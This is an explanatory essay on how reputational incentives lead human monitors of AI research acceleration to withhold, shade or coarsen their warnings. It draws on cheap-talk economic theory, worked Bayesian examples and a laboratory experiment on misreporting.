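# How concern for reputation distorts expert warnings about accelerating AI progress

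## What monitors of AI progress report, and how they are judged

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and repair research software, and a small number of people and organisations try to estimate how much this speeds up AI progress. Governments, companies and the public act on what these monitors publish, and a year or two later they remember who was right. Monitors know this, and it can change the estimates they publish. Economists have studied the same problem among managers, stock analysts and consultants for more than thirty years, and have found that wanting to look well informed often conflicts with reporting honestly.

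A monitor is any person or organization that reports on how fast AI is progressing. The monitor's audience is everyone who reads the reports, acts on them and later judges the monitor.

### Who the monitors are

Some monitors are outside evaluators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, says its purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The team studied performance data for released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams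 Building AI* (2026). As a condition of access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. The company redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, according to a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Epoch AI, a research group, works mainly from public results. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, so that readers can compare models over time. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that someone looking only at released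 models could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. Data on Anthropic's internal models rule this out.

The United Kingdom's government set up its own monitor, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems. It found that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. It also told readers not to treat the report as a forecast, and acknowledged that its tests may generally underestimate what the models can do.

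The laboratories also report on themselves. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup at less than twofold (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). A laboratory's risk team sees more than anyone else, but it is reporting on its own employer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks were low, but concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

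Finally, forecasters predict what will happen, whether alone, in small teams or in panels that combine many people's estimates. Because they give dates and numbers, readers can score their predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. In July 2026 they revised the figure to about 75%.

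### What acceleration means

AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, uses the term "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI systems. This delegation can reinforce itself, because more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. If this loop ran without any human intervention, it would be what researchers call recursive self-improvement.

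Acceleration is a weaker condition. It means that AI progress is speeding up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. A company that triples its chip purchases will probably improve its models faster, but that is not acceleration in this sense. Anthropic's safety policy sets a similar condition. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold requires progress, observed or expected, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. A monitor therefore has to measure the rate of progress and then explain it, and can go wrong at either step. METR's team was confident that growth in training compute (the computing power used to make a model) did not account for the change at Anthropic. Lorica notes that the team's estimate that AI assistance accounted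 for about 80% of the current acceleration was tentative.

"Twice as fast" can also mislead, because it may refer to the models' overall improvement or to the researchers' work, and the two differ a great deal. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains that overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, software progress must triple for the overall growth rate to double. If software used to supply two thirds, it must progress two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

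Researchers' labour is only one input to better software, because testing ideas takes computing power. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so a twofold to threefold gain in software takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the labour figure to perhaps ten, since faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and adds that Anthropic's staff informally estimate the speed-up of their own work at about twelve. One honest monitor could therefore report a factor of two for software progress while another reported a factor of ten for labour at the same laboratory in the same month, and a reader who missed the difference would conclude that one of them was exaggerating.

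### Evidence, belief and alarms

Suppose a monitor and its audience both begin the year thinking there is a 10% chance that progress at some laboratory has started accelerating. This shared belief is called the prior. The monitor then sees internal data that the audience cannot. This private evidence is called a signal, and it may be wrong. Suppose it points to acceleration in 80% of cases where the acceleration is real and in 20% of cases where it is not.

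What should the monitor believe after a positive signal? Imagine 100 laboratories like this one. Ten are accelerating, and eight of those produce a positive signal. Ninety are not, and 18 of those produce one anyway. That makes 26 positive signals, of which eight are genuine. In the notation of Bayes' rule, which tells us how to combine a prior with new evidence:

P(acceleration | positive signal) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

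The posterior is 31%. The evidence has tripled the probability of acceleration, but acceleration is still less likely than not. A monitor reports truthfully by letting the audience learn the signal or the posterior without distortion. Publishing "31%" here is therefore truthful, even though the monitor may look timid to someone who has seen the data.

Audiences often want a warning rather than a number. A monitor can raise a false alarm, which is a warning after which the event does not happen, or miss an event by giving no warning before it. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms. If a monitor issues 40 warnings and the event follows ten of them, the ratio is 75%. Missed events do not affect the ratio, so a monitor can improve it by staying silent in doubtful cases.

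It may be unclear even afterwards whether AI progress accelerated, whereas it is usually clear whether a storm took place. According to Lorica, the estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Two careful readers could therefore disagree afterwards about whether a warning of a doubling was a false alarm.

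### When a warning is worth giving

Consider a warner who cares about nothing except harm. A precaution costs C, and if the event comes the precaution prevents a loss of L. Call the probability of the event p. Taking the precaution costs C for certain and saves L with probability p, so it pays on average when pL is greater than C, which is to say when

p > C/L

This warner issues a warning when the probability of the loss exceeds the alarm threshold, C/L. If precautions cost C = 1 and prevent a loss of L = 100, the threshold is 1%. A hundred warnings issued at exactly that probability would cost 100 in precautions and prevent, on average, one loss of 100, so the warner would break even with 99 false alarms. At a probability of 2%, the same hundred warnings would still cost 100 but would prevent an average of 200 in losses, so issuing them would be right even though about 98 would be false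 alarms.

In an essay on the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the AI researcher Katja Grace observes that the boy lied, but people now make the same accusation against anyone whose alarm did not end in disaster, honest or not. Grace suspects that some people who see real dangers in AI keep quiet for fear of it. A single warning that passes without disaster is very weak evidence against the person who gave it, so an audience has little reason to withdraw its trust after a first false alarm. For example, one person might say "2%" and be exactly right, while another says "2%" about things that cannot happen. If the two were equally likely at first, the odds that a warner is the accurate one are still 0.98 to 1 after one warning and no disaster. Even the accurate warner would have a 36% chance of giving 50 such warnings without a disaster.

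The 99-in-100 figure is an upper limit and does not excuse every bad record. A monitor with a 1% threshold will also warn when the probability is 20% or 60%, so its overall false alarm ratio should be well below 99%. The rule also assumes that the audience takes the precaution each time and that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is rarely true. A safety team may think a month's delay is minor compared with the harm it could prevent, while a company with a product to sell may set its threshold ten times higher. Both receive the same public warnings, so the company will consider far more of them not worth heeding. Some precautions also prevent the event itself rather than just the damage, and a warning that worked is then recorded as a false alarm.

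### Why a monitor's interest is different

C and L fall mostly on people other than the monitor. The monitor is judged on whether it looked accurate and impartial, and its influence depends on both. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents AISI's report as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". By that standard, an alarm that came to nothing would be embarrassing. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies have provided the access and computing credits it uses in its research. METR needs the companies to consider it fair and the public to consider it independent of them.

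Readers sometimes judge a monitor on only part of what it wrote. AP (2026) reported in its summary line that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, but left out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. If the doubling later looks wrong, most people will remember that line and not the restriction.

If the monitor with a posterior of 31% cared only about harm, it would send the warning with C/L at 1%, or even at 25%. If it mainly wanted to be right more often than wrong, it would stay silent because the probability is below 50%. Both choices follow from sound reasoning about the same evidence and belief, but they serve different goals.

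Silence is only one way a report can differ from the evidence. Understatement is reporting less than the evidence supports, such as publishing 15% instead of 31%, or giving no warning at all. Herding is repeating what other monitors have said despite one's own evidence, for instance publishing 10% because three respected groups have just done so. Exaggeration is moving the report further from the prior than the evidence warrants, say to 60%. A published 10% might be understatement, herding, or the honest posterior of a monitor whose signal was weak, and no one can tell which without knowing what the monitor saw.

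Concern for reputation can also push monitors to speak up, because they can be criticized for what they fail to anticipate. When METR's assessment came out, Mowshowitz faulted METR's team for not having expected a substantial acceleration, and told readers that anyone now substantially changing their mind had previously made a mistake.

### Where the theory comes from

Economists first studied this problem in managers. Holmstrom's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which first circulated in 1982, examines what happens when an employer cannot observe a manager's ability directly and has to infer it from performance. Pay depends on assessed ability, so what the manager does today affects tomorrow's wage even when no contract links the two. The manager therefore has a reason to influence what the employer learns. Part of the paper concerns managers whose ability lies in having more precise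 information about an investment, and the later work on experts developed from this part.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that when managers decide one after another, a manager may copy an earlier manager's investment and ignore substantial private information. This can be rational for someone protecting a reputation, even though it is wasteful for society. Their explanation assumed that able managers tend to receive similar signals, so that agreement looks like a mark of ability. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen later showed that herding arises in the same model without this assumption, except in degenerate cases.

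*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), by the same two economists, drops the other managers and studies a lone expert. The expert reports to an evaluator, with no direct penalty for any message, and the evaluator later sees what happened and revises an opinion of the expert's ability. Older theories of advice had explained dishonesty by a conflict of interest, in which the adviser and the listener prefer different choices. This expert has no stake in any decision and wants only to seem well informed, yet honest reporting still fails in all but a few specially balanced cases. In the paper's main examples, the expert leans toward what everyone already expected, because an extreme report looks too much like the product of a poor signal. Experts who know how good they are may instead exaggerate, if the audience takes their stated beliefs at face value.

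## Withholding evidence of an event thought unlikely

A monitor whose main goal is to be right more often than wrong will keep quiet about anything less likely than not. Ottaviani and Sørensen show, in the simplest version of their theory of reputational cheap talk, that an expert who wants only to seem well informed can end up with this goal. Such an expert hides evidence of any event the audience thinks sufficiently unlikely.

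### One monitor and a yes-or-no question

Suppose AI progress at some laboratory is either accelerating or not. The monitor and its audience share a prior probability, q, that it is accelerating. The monitor then receives a yes-or-no signal, which is right with probability (1 + t)/2, where t is the monitor's ability, a number between 0 and 1. The signal is no better than a coin toss when t is 0 and always right when t is 1. Nobody, including the monitor, knows t, but everyone knows its expected value, E, so they initially assign a probability of (1 + E)/2 to the signal being right.

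It is fair to assume that a monitor of AI acceleration does not know its own ability, since hardly anyone has a long record of measuring acceleration.

Next, the monitor reports either "acceleration" or "no acceleration". It cannot prove what signal it saw, and it cares only about what the audience will think of its ability once the outcome is known. Publishing no warning amounts to reporting "no acceleration", because most readers will interpret silence that way.

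### When honesty pays

To find out whether honesty can last, suppose the audience believes every report is truthful. Would the monitor have a reason to abuse that trust?

Suppose a monitor is equally likely to be good or weak. Good monitors have an ability of 0.9, so their signals are right 95% of the time, and weak ones have an ability of 0.3, so theirs are right 65% of the time. Expected ability is E = 0.6, and the signal is right 80% of the time on average. When a report proves correct, the audience raises its probability that the monitor is good from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.65), or about 59%. When a report proves wrong, the audience lowers that probability from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5%.

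These two figures are the same whichever state occurs. A monitor earns as much credit for correctly reporting no acceleration as for correctly reporting one, because good monitors outperform weak ones by the same margin in both cases. The monitor therefore does best by reporting whichever state it considers more likely after seeing its signal. It will report its signal truthfully only if acceleration is at least 50% likely after a positive signal and at most 50% likely after a negative one.

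Write r for the signal's accuracy, (1 + E)/2. By Bayes' rule, a positive signal makes acceleration at least as likely as not when

qr ≥ (1 − q)(1 − r), which simplifies to q ≥ 1 − r

A negative signal makes acceleration no more likely than not when

q(1 − r) ≤ (1 − q)r, which simplifies to q ≤ r

Putting the two together and writing r out in terms of E gives the condition for truthful reporting:

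(1 − E)/2 ≤ q ≤ (1 + E)/2

With E = 0.6, the monitor can report honestly as long as the prior is between 20% and 80%. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) states the same condition in terms of accuracy. If the audience is 90% sure of the answer, only a monitor that is right at least 90% of the time can report honestly.

### A positive signal at a prior of 5%

If the prior is instead 5% and the monitor's signal is still right 80% of the time, then of 1,000 laboratories like this one, 50 are accelerating, and 40 of those produce a positive signal. Of the 950 that are not accelerating, 190 also produce a positive signal. A monitor that sees a positive signal should put the probability of acceleration at 40/230, or about 17%. The signal more than triples the probability, but "no acceleration" is still the safer report by a wide margin.

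Saying "no acceleration" is safer for the monitor's reputation than warning. If the monitor warns, it has a 17% chance of being right, in which case the audience will put the probability that it is good at 59%, and an 83% chance of being wrong, in which case the audience will put that probability at 12.5%. The average is about 21%. If it says "no acceleration" instead, it has an 83% chance of being right and a 17% chance of being wrong, which raises the average to about 51%.

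The gap is so large because, at this prior, a positive signal is evidence that the monitor is weak. Good monitors see a positive signal in 9.5% of cases, compared with 36.5% for weak monitors, whose positive signals are mostly errors. A monitor that finds evidence of something so improbable should therefore think less of its own competence, and it doesn't want its audience to do the same. Ottaviani and Sørensen give this as the reason an expert with an unlikely signal pretends to have seen the likely one.

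Even if a correct warning convinced the entire audience that a monitor was good, raising its reputation to 100%, a monitor with a 17% chance of being right would have a better expected reputation if it stayed silent. Its reputation would average only about 28% after a warning, against 51% after silence. The prospect of fame for correctly warning about something nobody expected would favor a warning only if the monitor valued fame more than the audience's confidence in its ability, so that one spectacular success made up for several failures.

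Evidence would have to be much better to make the event as likely as not. A prior of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. A signal that is right 80% of the time multiplies those odds by four, giving 4 to 19, or about 17%. Reaching even odds means multiplying them by 19, which requires a signal that is right 95% of the time.

### What the silence costs

The harm from this silence depends on what the audience would have done with the information. In *Information aggregation in debate*, the decision-maker acts only when the probability of acceleration passes 50%, and so loses nothing when a lone expert keeps quiet. The probability is 17% after a positive signal and 1.3% after a negative one, so the decision-maker would not act in either case.

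Withholding evidence harms the audience when precautions cost little compared with the harm they prevent. By the C/L benchmark, a precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10 is worth taking above a probability of 10%, so the audience should take it after a positive signal but not after a negative one. Across the 1,000 laboratories, an audience with honest reports would take 230 precautions and suffer ten unprevented losses of 10, at a total cost of 330. An audience without reports has only the 5% prior, so it would take no precautions and suffer 50 losses, at a cost of 500. The monitor's concern for its reputation has therefore cost its audience 170, even though the monitor only ever reported the state it considered more likely.

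Under the benchmark, a threshold of 1% justifies the precaution even before the monitor reports, because the prior is already 5%. An audience that understood the monitor's incentives would take the precaution whatever the monitor reported. A trusting audience with a threshold of, say, 3% is in more danger, because it takes silence for a negative signal, lowers its estimate from 5% to 1.3% and drops a precaution that the prior alone had justified. Meanwhile, the monitor may be withholding evidence that puts the probability at 17%.

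### An audience that sees through it

A rational audience would stop trusting the monitor, because it would work out that at a prior of 5% the monitor reports "no acceleration" after either signal. This is pooling, and a pooled report contains no information, so the audience still thinks acceleration has a 5% probability after reading it. The audience also learns nothing about the monitor. A weak monitor would have reported the same thing, so the monitor gets no credit when "no acceleration" turns out to be correct.

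So the monitor's caution does not help its reputation, which stays at 50%, the same as its average over many cases of honest reporting. The present audience loses evidence about acceleration, and anyone who later has to choose between monitors has less evidence about which are good.

A monitor could not expect to improve its reputation by breaking the pattern alone. Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that the audience treats an unexpected message as equivalent to an expected one, so it would ignore a lone alarm. If the audience instead believed the alarm and judged the monitor by it, the monitor would expect its reputation to fall to 21%, when staying quiet would have kept it at 50%.

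The condition for truthful reporting identifies the priors at which honesty is possible, but worse outcomes can also occur at those priors. One is pooling, because if the audience expects the reports to be uninformative and ignores them, the monitor has no reason to make them informative. Another is a mixed outcome in which, for example, at a prior of 40% with E = 0.6, a monitor with a positive signal might warn only half the time.

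Experts withhold less evidence when they know their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when the prior strongly favors one outcome, able experts always report a signal that points the other way and weaker ones sometimes do, because contradicting the audience is taken as a sign of confidence. In this version of the model, experts' reports convey some information whatever the prior.

### When the audience already expects acceleration

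Nothing in the argument depends on acceleration being the unlikely state. Raise the prior to 90% and give the same monitor a negative signal. The probability of acceleration falls to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

Even after the monitor sees evidence against acceleration, it considers acceleration more likely than not, so it reports acceleration and withholds the evidence. This happens whenever the prior probability of acceleration is above 80%. A monitor could withhold warnings one year and reassurance the next even if its motives and skill stayed the same.

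Experts who care about seeming expert slant their reports toward what their audience already believes, and this holds well beyond the yes-or-no case. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) describes this slant as a common theme of the research on such experts. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* applies the idea to news. Readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is will reasonably think better of it when its reports fit what they already believed, so newspapers slant their reports toward those beliefs, even though this may leave everyone worse off.

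Priors about AI can change quickly. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) described that much AI-driven acceleration as "very unexpected", and all of them now forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. A monitor that reported a slowdown would contradict readers who had just changed their views in this way, while sceptics would take the same finding as a sign of good judgement. Ottaviani and Sørensen model an expert who faces one audience with one prior, but real monitors have several audiences and presumably lean toward the one whose opinion matters most to them.

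Gentzkow and Shapiro also predict less bias when readers get independent evidence of the truth. This matters a great deal for acceleration, because the outcome may stay in dispute. At a prior of 30%, well inside the range where honesty is possible, a positive signal raises the probability of acceleration to 63%, so a monitor that expects the truth to come out will publish it. If the truth never comes out, the audience can judge the monitor only by what it reported. At this prior, good monitors see positive signals less often than weak monitors do (32% of cases versus 44%), so a warning lowers the monitor's reputation to 42%, while reporting "no acceleration" raises it to 55%. Without a visible outcome, the monitor can be honest only when the prior is exactly 50%.

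### Crystal balls in the laboratory

These claims are hard to test on working experts because researchers rarely know what evidence an expert had before reporting. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, avoided this problem by creating the evidence themselves. In a laboratory at Bocconi University in Milan, they assigned 94 participants to be either reporters or evaluators.

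The evidence came from balls with a shell around a hidden core, where the shell and core were each blue or orange. The core stood for the true state of the world and the shell for the reporter's signal. A computer drew each ball from one of two equally likely urns. Shell and core always matched in the informative urn, while their colours were unrelated in the uninformative urn. The reporter saw the shell, without knowing which urn the ball had come from, and reported "blue" or "orange". The evaluator then saw the report and the core, and stated a probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this probability was higher, and evaluators earned more when it was more accurate.

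Blue was always the more likely core, so "blue" corresponds to "no acceleration" and an orange shell to evidence of something unexpected. To keep the task simple, the experimenters let reporters misreport only orange shells. Before seeing the shell, each reporter chose either to report its color or to say "blue" regardless. Players were randomly paired anew in each of the 64 rounds, and the analysis focuses on the later rounds at each prior, when players had some experience.

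Expected ability in this game is 0.5, since one urn is perfect and the other useless. A shell therefore matches the core 75% of the time, and honesty is possible up to a prior of 75%. Meloso and colleagues chose one prior below that limit and one above it. When 60% of the cores were blue, an orange shell hid a blue core a third of the time, so a reporter who trusted the evaluator to believe the report did best by being honest. When 80% were blue, an orange shell hid a blue core four times out of seven, so "blue" was the better guess even after seeing an orange shell.

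| | 60% of cores blue | 80% of cores blue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a blue core behind an orange shell | 33% | 57% |
| Reporters choosing the truthful plan | 49% | 37% |
| Average rating after a correct "blue" | 54% | 56% |
| Rating that reporters' real behaviour justified | 57% | 55% |
| Average rating after a wrong "blue" | 35% | 30% |
| Rating that reporters' real behaviour justified | 40% | 44% |

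Reporters were less honest when the prior was more lopsided, as the theory predicts. But the difference was only 12 percentage points, while the theory allows for a swing from complete honesty to none. Even at the 60% prior, about half of the plans were dishonest. Honesty paid better there, given how the evaluators behaved, but so slightly that a reporter could easily have missed it. Reporters became more dishonest with experience at the 80% prior, where dishonesty paid clearly better, but experience made no significant difference at the 60% prior.

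These averages combine reporters who behaved very differently. Meloso and colleagues grouped the reporters by behaviour and found that 41% misreported most of the time at both priors. Another 15% mostly told the truth at the 60% prior and mostly misreported at the 80% prior. These two groups, a little over half of the reporters, fit the theory, which predicts complete pooling at the 80% prior and allows pooling at the 60% prior. A further 30% were truthful at both priors, even where it cost them money, which Meloso and colleagues attribute to a dislike of lying. The rest fitted no clear pattern. Complete pooling did not occur at the 80% prior because too many people were willing to give up money to tell the truth.

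### Evaluators who mistook accuracy for honesty

Evaluators were too harsh on wrong reports of "blue" at the 80% prior, giving an average rating of 30% when 44% would have been right. A wrong "blue" should count heavily against a reporter known to be honest, because it means that the shell did not match the core, which never happens with the informative urn. It should count for less if reporters often say "blue" whatever they see. Misreporting was more common at the 80% prior, so evaluators should have been more lenient there, but they were harsher.

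Evaluators behaved as though reporters were more honest at the 80% prior. Meloso and colleagues can reproduce this pattern by assuming that evaluators took an accurate report as a sign of honesty and an inaccurate one as a sign of lying. When most cores are blue, someone who always says "blue" is usually right, and so looks honest. The same confusion could easily arise about AI. When little is happening, a monitor that never warns builds up a record of accuracy, and its readers may come to believe it would have told them if it had seen something.

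The mistake also increased the penalty for silence, since reporters who had said "blue" lost heavily when the core turned out to be orange. This weakened the incentive to misreport, but not enough to make honesty the better choice at the 80% prior.

To separate the reporters' behaviour from the evaluators' confusion, Meloso and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with computers and recruited new reporters. In one version, with 47 participants, the computer applied Bayes' rule and treated every report as truthful. Honest plans became 17 percentage points more common at the 60% prior, reaching about two thirds of all plans, but their share did not change at the 80% prior. In another version, with 48 participants, the computer started with no assumption about how honest reporters were and estimated it from experience. At both priors, reporters behaved as they had with human evaluators.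 They misreported nearly half the time early on, so the computer never came to rate their reports as reliable, and honesty never became clearly worthwhile.

Trust can support honesty when the question is open, but it forms slowly and has no effect when the audience is already nearly sure of the answer. On this evidence, an AI company or government that announced full confidence in its monitors would not hear more warnings about events that everyone considers unlikely.

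Todesco's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable* quotes Ottaviani's advice that firms should trust experts more when the outcome is uncertain, because an expert's word is otherwise "not only less valuable but also less trustworthy". This advice needs qualifying for warnings, because a monitor that contradicts a confident audience has little to gain by inventing its evidence. Reassuring reports are the ones that should be trusted less. Suppose that monitors facing a 5% prior published their positive signals 37% of the time, which was the rate of honest plans in the laboratory experiment under its more lopsided prior. A warning would still raise the probability of acceleration to 17%, but the absence of a warning would lower it only to about 3.8%. If monitors published every positive signal, the absence of a warning would lower it to 1.3%.

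### From students to institutions

The finding that people withhold more when the prior is more lopsided probably carries over from university laboratories to METR or a government institute. Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, reviewed experiments on children, the elderly, professionals, rats and pigeons. The direction in which behaviour responds to a change in circumstances was mostly the same across populations, and the differences were almost entirely in the size of the response. The American Economic Association's account of work by Snowberg and Yariv, which compared students' survey answers with those of other groups, is similarly favourable to campus laboratories as a source of general insights. The figures of 49% and 37% probably do not carry over, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how many warnings real monitors suppress.

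The experiment also lacked features of institutional monitoring that could make real monitors more honest than the students. Pairings changed at random each round, so reporters had little chance to build a reputation with any one evaluator. Reporters also worked alone, whereas members of an evaluation team have colleagues who have seen the same data and may object if it is left out of the report. Finally, a misleading "blue" cost an evaluator a little money, but a monitor that withholds evidence of acceleration may expose many people to harm and may know it.

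Other differences, however, could make a monitor of AI progress more likely than the students to stay silent. A monitor's livelihood may depend on its reputation, while the students were playing for a few dozen euros. The students also knew exactly what was in the urns and saw the core at the end of the round. A monitor can be unsure how reliable its own methods are, and its audience may never agree on what happened, which in the theory makes silence more attractive.

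Not every experiment finds that reputation has this effect. *Reputational Herding in Financial Markets* (Roider and Voskort, 2016) describes a laboratory market in which participants acting as employers set investors' wages after watching how they invested. Many investors followed the trend even when they had no reputation to protect, and adding reputational concerns did not seem to create substantial herding. This result does not contradict Meloso and colleagues, because investors trading one after another in a market are in a different situation from a lone expert sending a report. But it does mean that a monitor's agreement with its audience is poor evidence of a reputational motive. To detect such a motive, an outsider would have to compare what the monitor published with the private evidence it held at the time, and Ottaviani and Sørensen note that researchers rarely have access to that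 evidence.

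## Moving estimates toward what is expected, and making them vague

Monitors of AI progress mostly publish numbers, such as METR's factor of two for Anthropic. A monitor that finds a doubling where everyone expected no change can therefore publish 1.5 or 1.2, whereas with a yes-or-no answer it could only announce the finding or hide it. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) worked out how far a forecaster who wants to look well informed would move such a number. They also showed why readers who understand the forecaster's motives cannot get an exact number from the forecaster.

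### The honest estimate

Let x be the true speed-up at some laboratory. Monitor and audience share a prior for x, a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean μ. Its precision, ν, is one divided by its variance, so a high ν means that everyone is fairly sure of the answer already. The monitor then sees a signal, s, which equals x plus a normally distributed error that averages zero. The signal's precision is τ. Bayes' rule gives

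honest estimate = ws + (1 − w)μ, where w = τ/(τ + ν)

The weight w is the signal's share of the total precision. Suppose the audience expects no speed-up (μ = 1) and the evidence points to a doubling (s = 2). If the expectation and the evidence are equally precise, w is one half and the honest estimate is 1.5, because on average half of any gap between the two is measurement error.

### Why a trusted monitor shades

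As in the yes-or-no model, nobody knows the monitor's ability, and an able monitor's signals tend to be close to the truth. Once the truth is known, the audience therefore wants to know how far the signal was from it. The audience never saw the signal, but it can infer it from the monitor's estimate if it assumes the estimate is honest. In the example, an honest estimate of 1.5 can only have come from a signal of 2.

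But the monitor itself believes that the truth is about 1.5. It expects the audience to discover that its signal was too high by about 0.5, and it would look better if the audience believed that the signal had been 1.5 all along. An honest monitor with a signal of 1.5 would have published 1.25, so this monitor publishes 1.25. In general, it replaces its signal with its honest estimate and then applies the honest formula a second time, which squares the weight:

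shaded estimate = w²s + (1 − w²)μ

If the prior and the signal's error both have a standard deviation of 0.5, shading reduces the monitor's expected squared gap between the truth and its apparent signal from 0.375 to 0.125. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, trace the conflict to information that everyone shares. The audience tries to remove this information from the forecast to judge what the forecaster contributed, while the forecaster wants credit for the whole forecast.

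The honest and shaded estimates differ by w(1 − w) times the surprise, s − μ. This difference is largest when w is one half, as in the example. A monitor with excellent evidence, say w = 0.9, would publish 1.81 instead of 1.9, which hardly matters. With poor evidence, say w = 0.2, it would publish 1.04 instead of 1.2, a small change in the number that removes four fifths of the warning.

The incentive disappears if the signal is perfect or if there is no prior information, and neither is true of AI acceleration. It also depends on the audience judging the signal behind the report. If the audience scored only the distance between the published number and the outcome, the forecaster would publish the honest estimate. Marinovic and colleagues point out that if the outcome were never revealed, a forecaster who cared only about reputation would publish μ itself, because any departure from μ would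 look like noise.

### Readers who expect shading

If the audience corrects for this shading, the monitor has a reason to shade more. An audience that knows the monitor uses w² in place of w can read 1.25 as a signal of 2. But the monitor still wants the audience to infer a signal of 1.5, so it must now publish 1.125. If the audience learns to correct for that too, the monitor publishes 1.0625. With each further correction, the published number moves closer to 1, where it contains no information. The same happens with any reporting rule that lets the audience recover the exact signal, so no such rule can last among people who understand each other's motives.

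Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the monitor can credibly give a vaguer report, saying only whether its signal was above or below μ, which is 1 here. A monitor with a signal above 1 expects the truth to be above 1 too, so it wants the audience to think its signal was on that side. With both standard deviations at 0.5, the audience should estimate a speed-up of 1.28 if it hears "above" and 0.72 if it hears "below".

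| Monitor's signal | Honest estimate | Shaded estimate, if the audience trusts it | Audience's estimate after "above" or "below" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.28 |

These coarse reports are unbiased but lose detail. Across all the laboratories for which a monitor says "above", the true speed-ups average 1.28, so readers who infer 1.28 from that report are right on average. Reporting the number honestly would halve the audience's expected squared error in this example, while "above" or "below" reduces it by about a third. The loss is worst when the evidence is extreme, because a monitor that saw signs of a tripling cannot distinguish itself from one that saw a faint hint. If a precaution is worth taking only when the estimate exceeds 1.5, no credible report from this monitor will trigger it.

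A coarse report can look precise, so decimal places don't prove that a monitor has revealed what it saw. Because this model puts no direct penalty on any choice of wording, a monitor could publish "1.28" whenever its signal was above expectation, and readers would learn exactly as much as from the word "above".

Shading can persist even when readers understand it, if the monitor also gains directly from the number it publishes. Marinovic and colleagues combine reputation with a contest prize, which pushes the published number in the opposite direction. In the example, the monitor publishes the honest 1.5 at one particular balance of the two motives. Doubling the relative weight on reputation lowers the published number to about 1.37, tripling it lowers the number to 1.21, and quadrupling it lowers the number to 1. Beyond four times the weight, only coarse reports are possible. Below that,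 a reader who knew how much the monitor cared about its reputation could undo the shading exactly, but outsiders can only guess how much it cares.

### How general the problem is

The yes-or-no model allows honest reporting only because it has just two signals. A monitor that lies must give the opposite report, which a slight temptation is not enough to make it do. When evidence comes in every strength, the expert can shift the report by a small amount, so even a slight temptation distorts it. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that honest reporting is then impossible for almost every combination of prior and reward, as long as the signal and the outcome together reveal something about ability. Even if honesty were possible for one combination, an arbitrarily small change in the prior or in the value the expert places on reputation could make it impossible.

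They give two special cases in which the expert still reports truthfully. In one, the expert's evidence is either exactly right or pure noise, so only the number it indicates has any chance of being exactly right. In the other, the prior treats all answers as equally likely, so there is no expected answer to move toward.

Some evidence, such as a laboratory's published spending on chips, reveals nothing about a monitor's ability, because any monitor would have read it equally well. The monitor can report this evidence truthfully only if it stays silent about the evidence that does reflect on its skill. If it wants to report both, the spending figures change what the audience expects from the rest of the report, so the monitor has a reason to distort those figures too.

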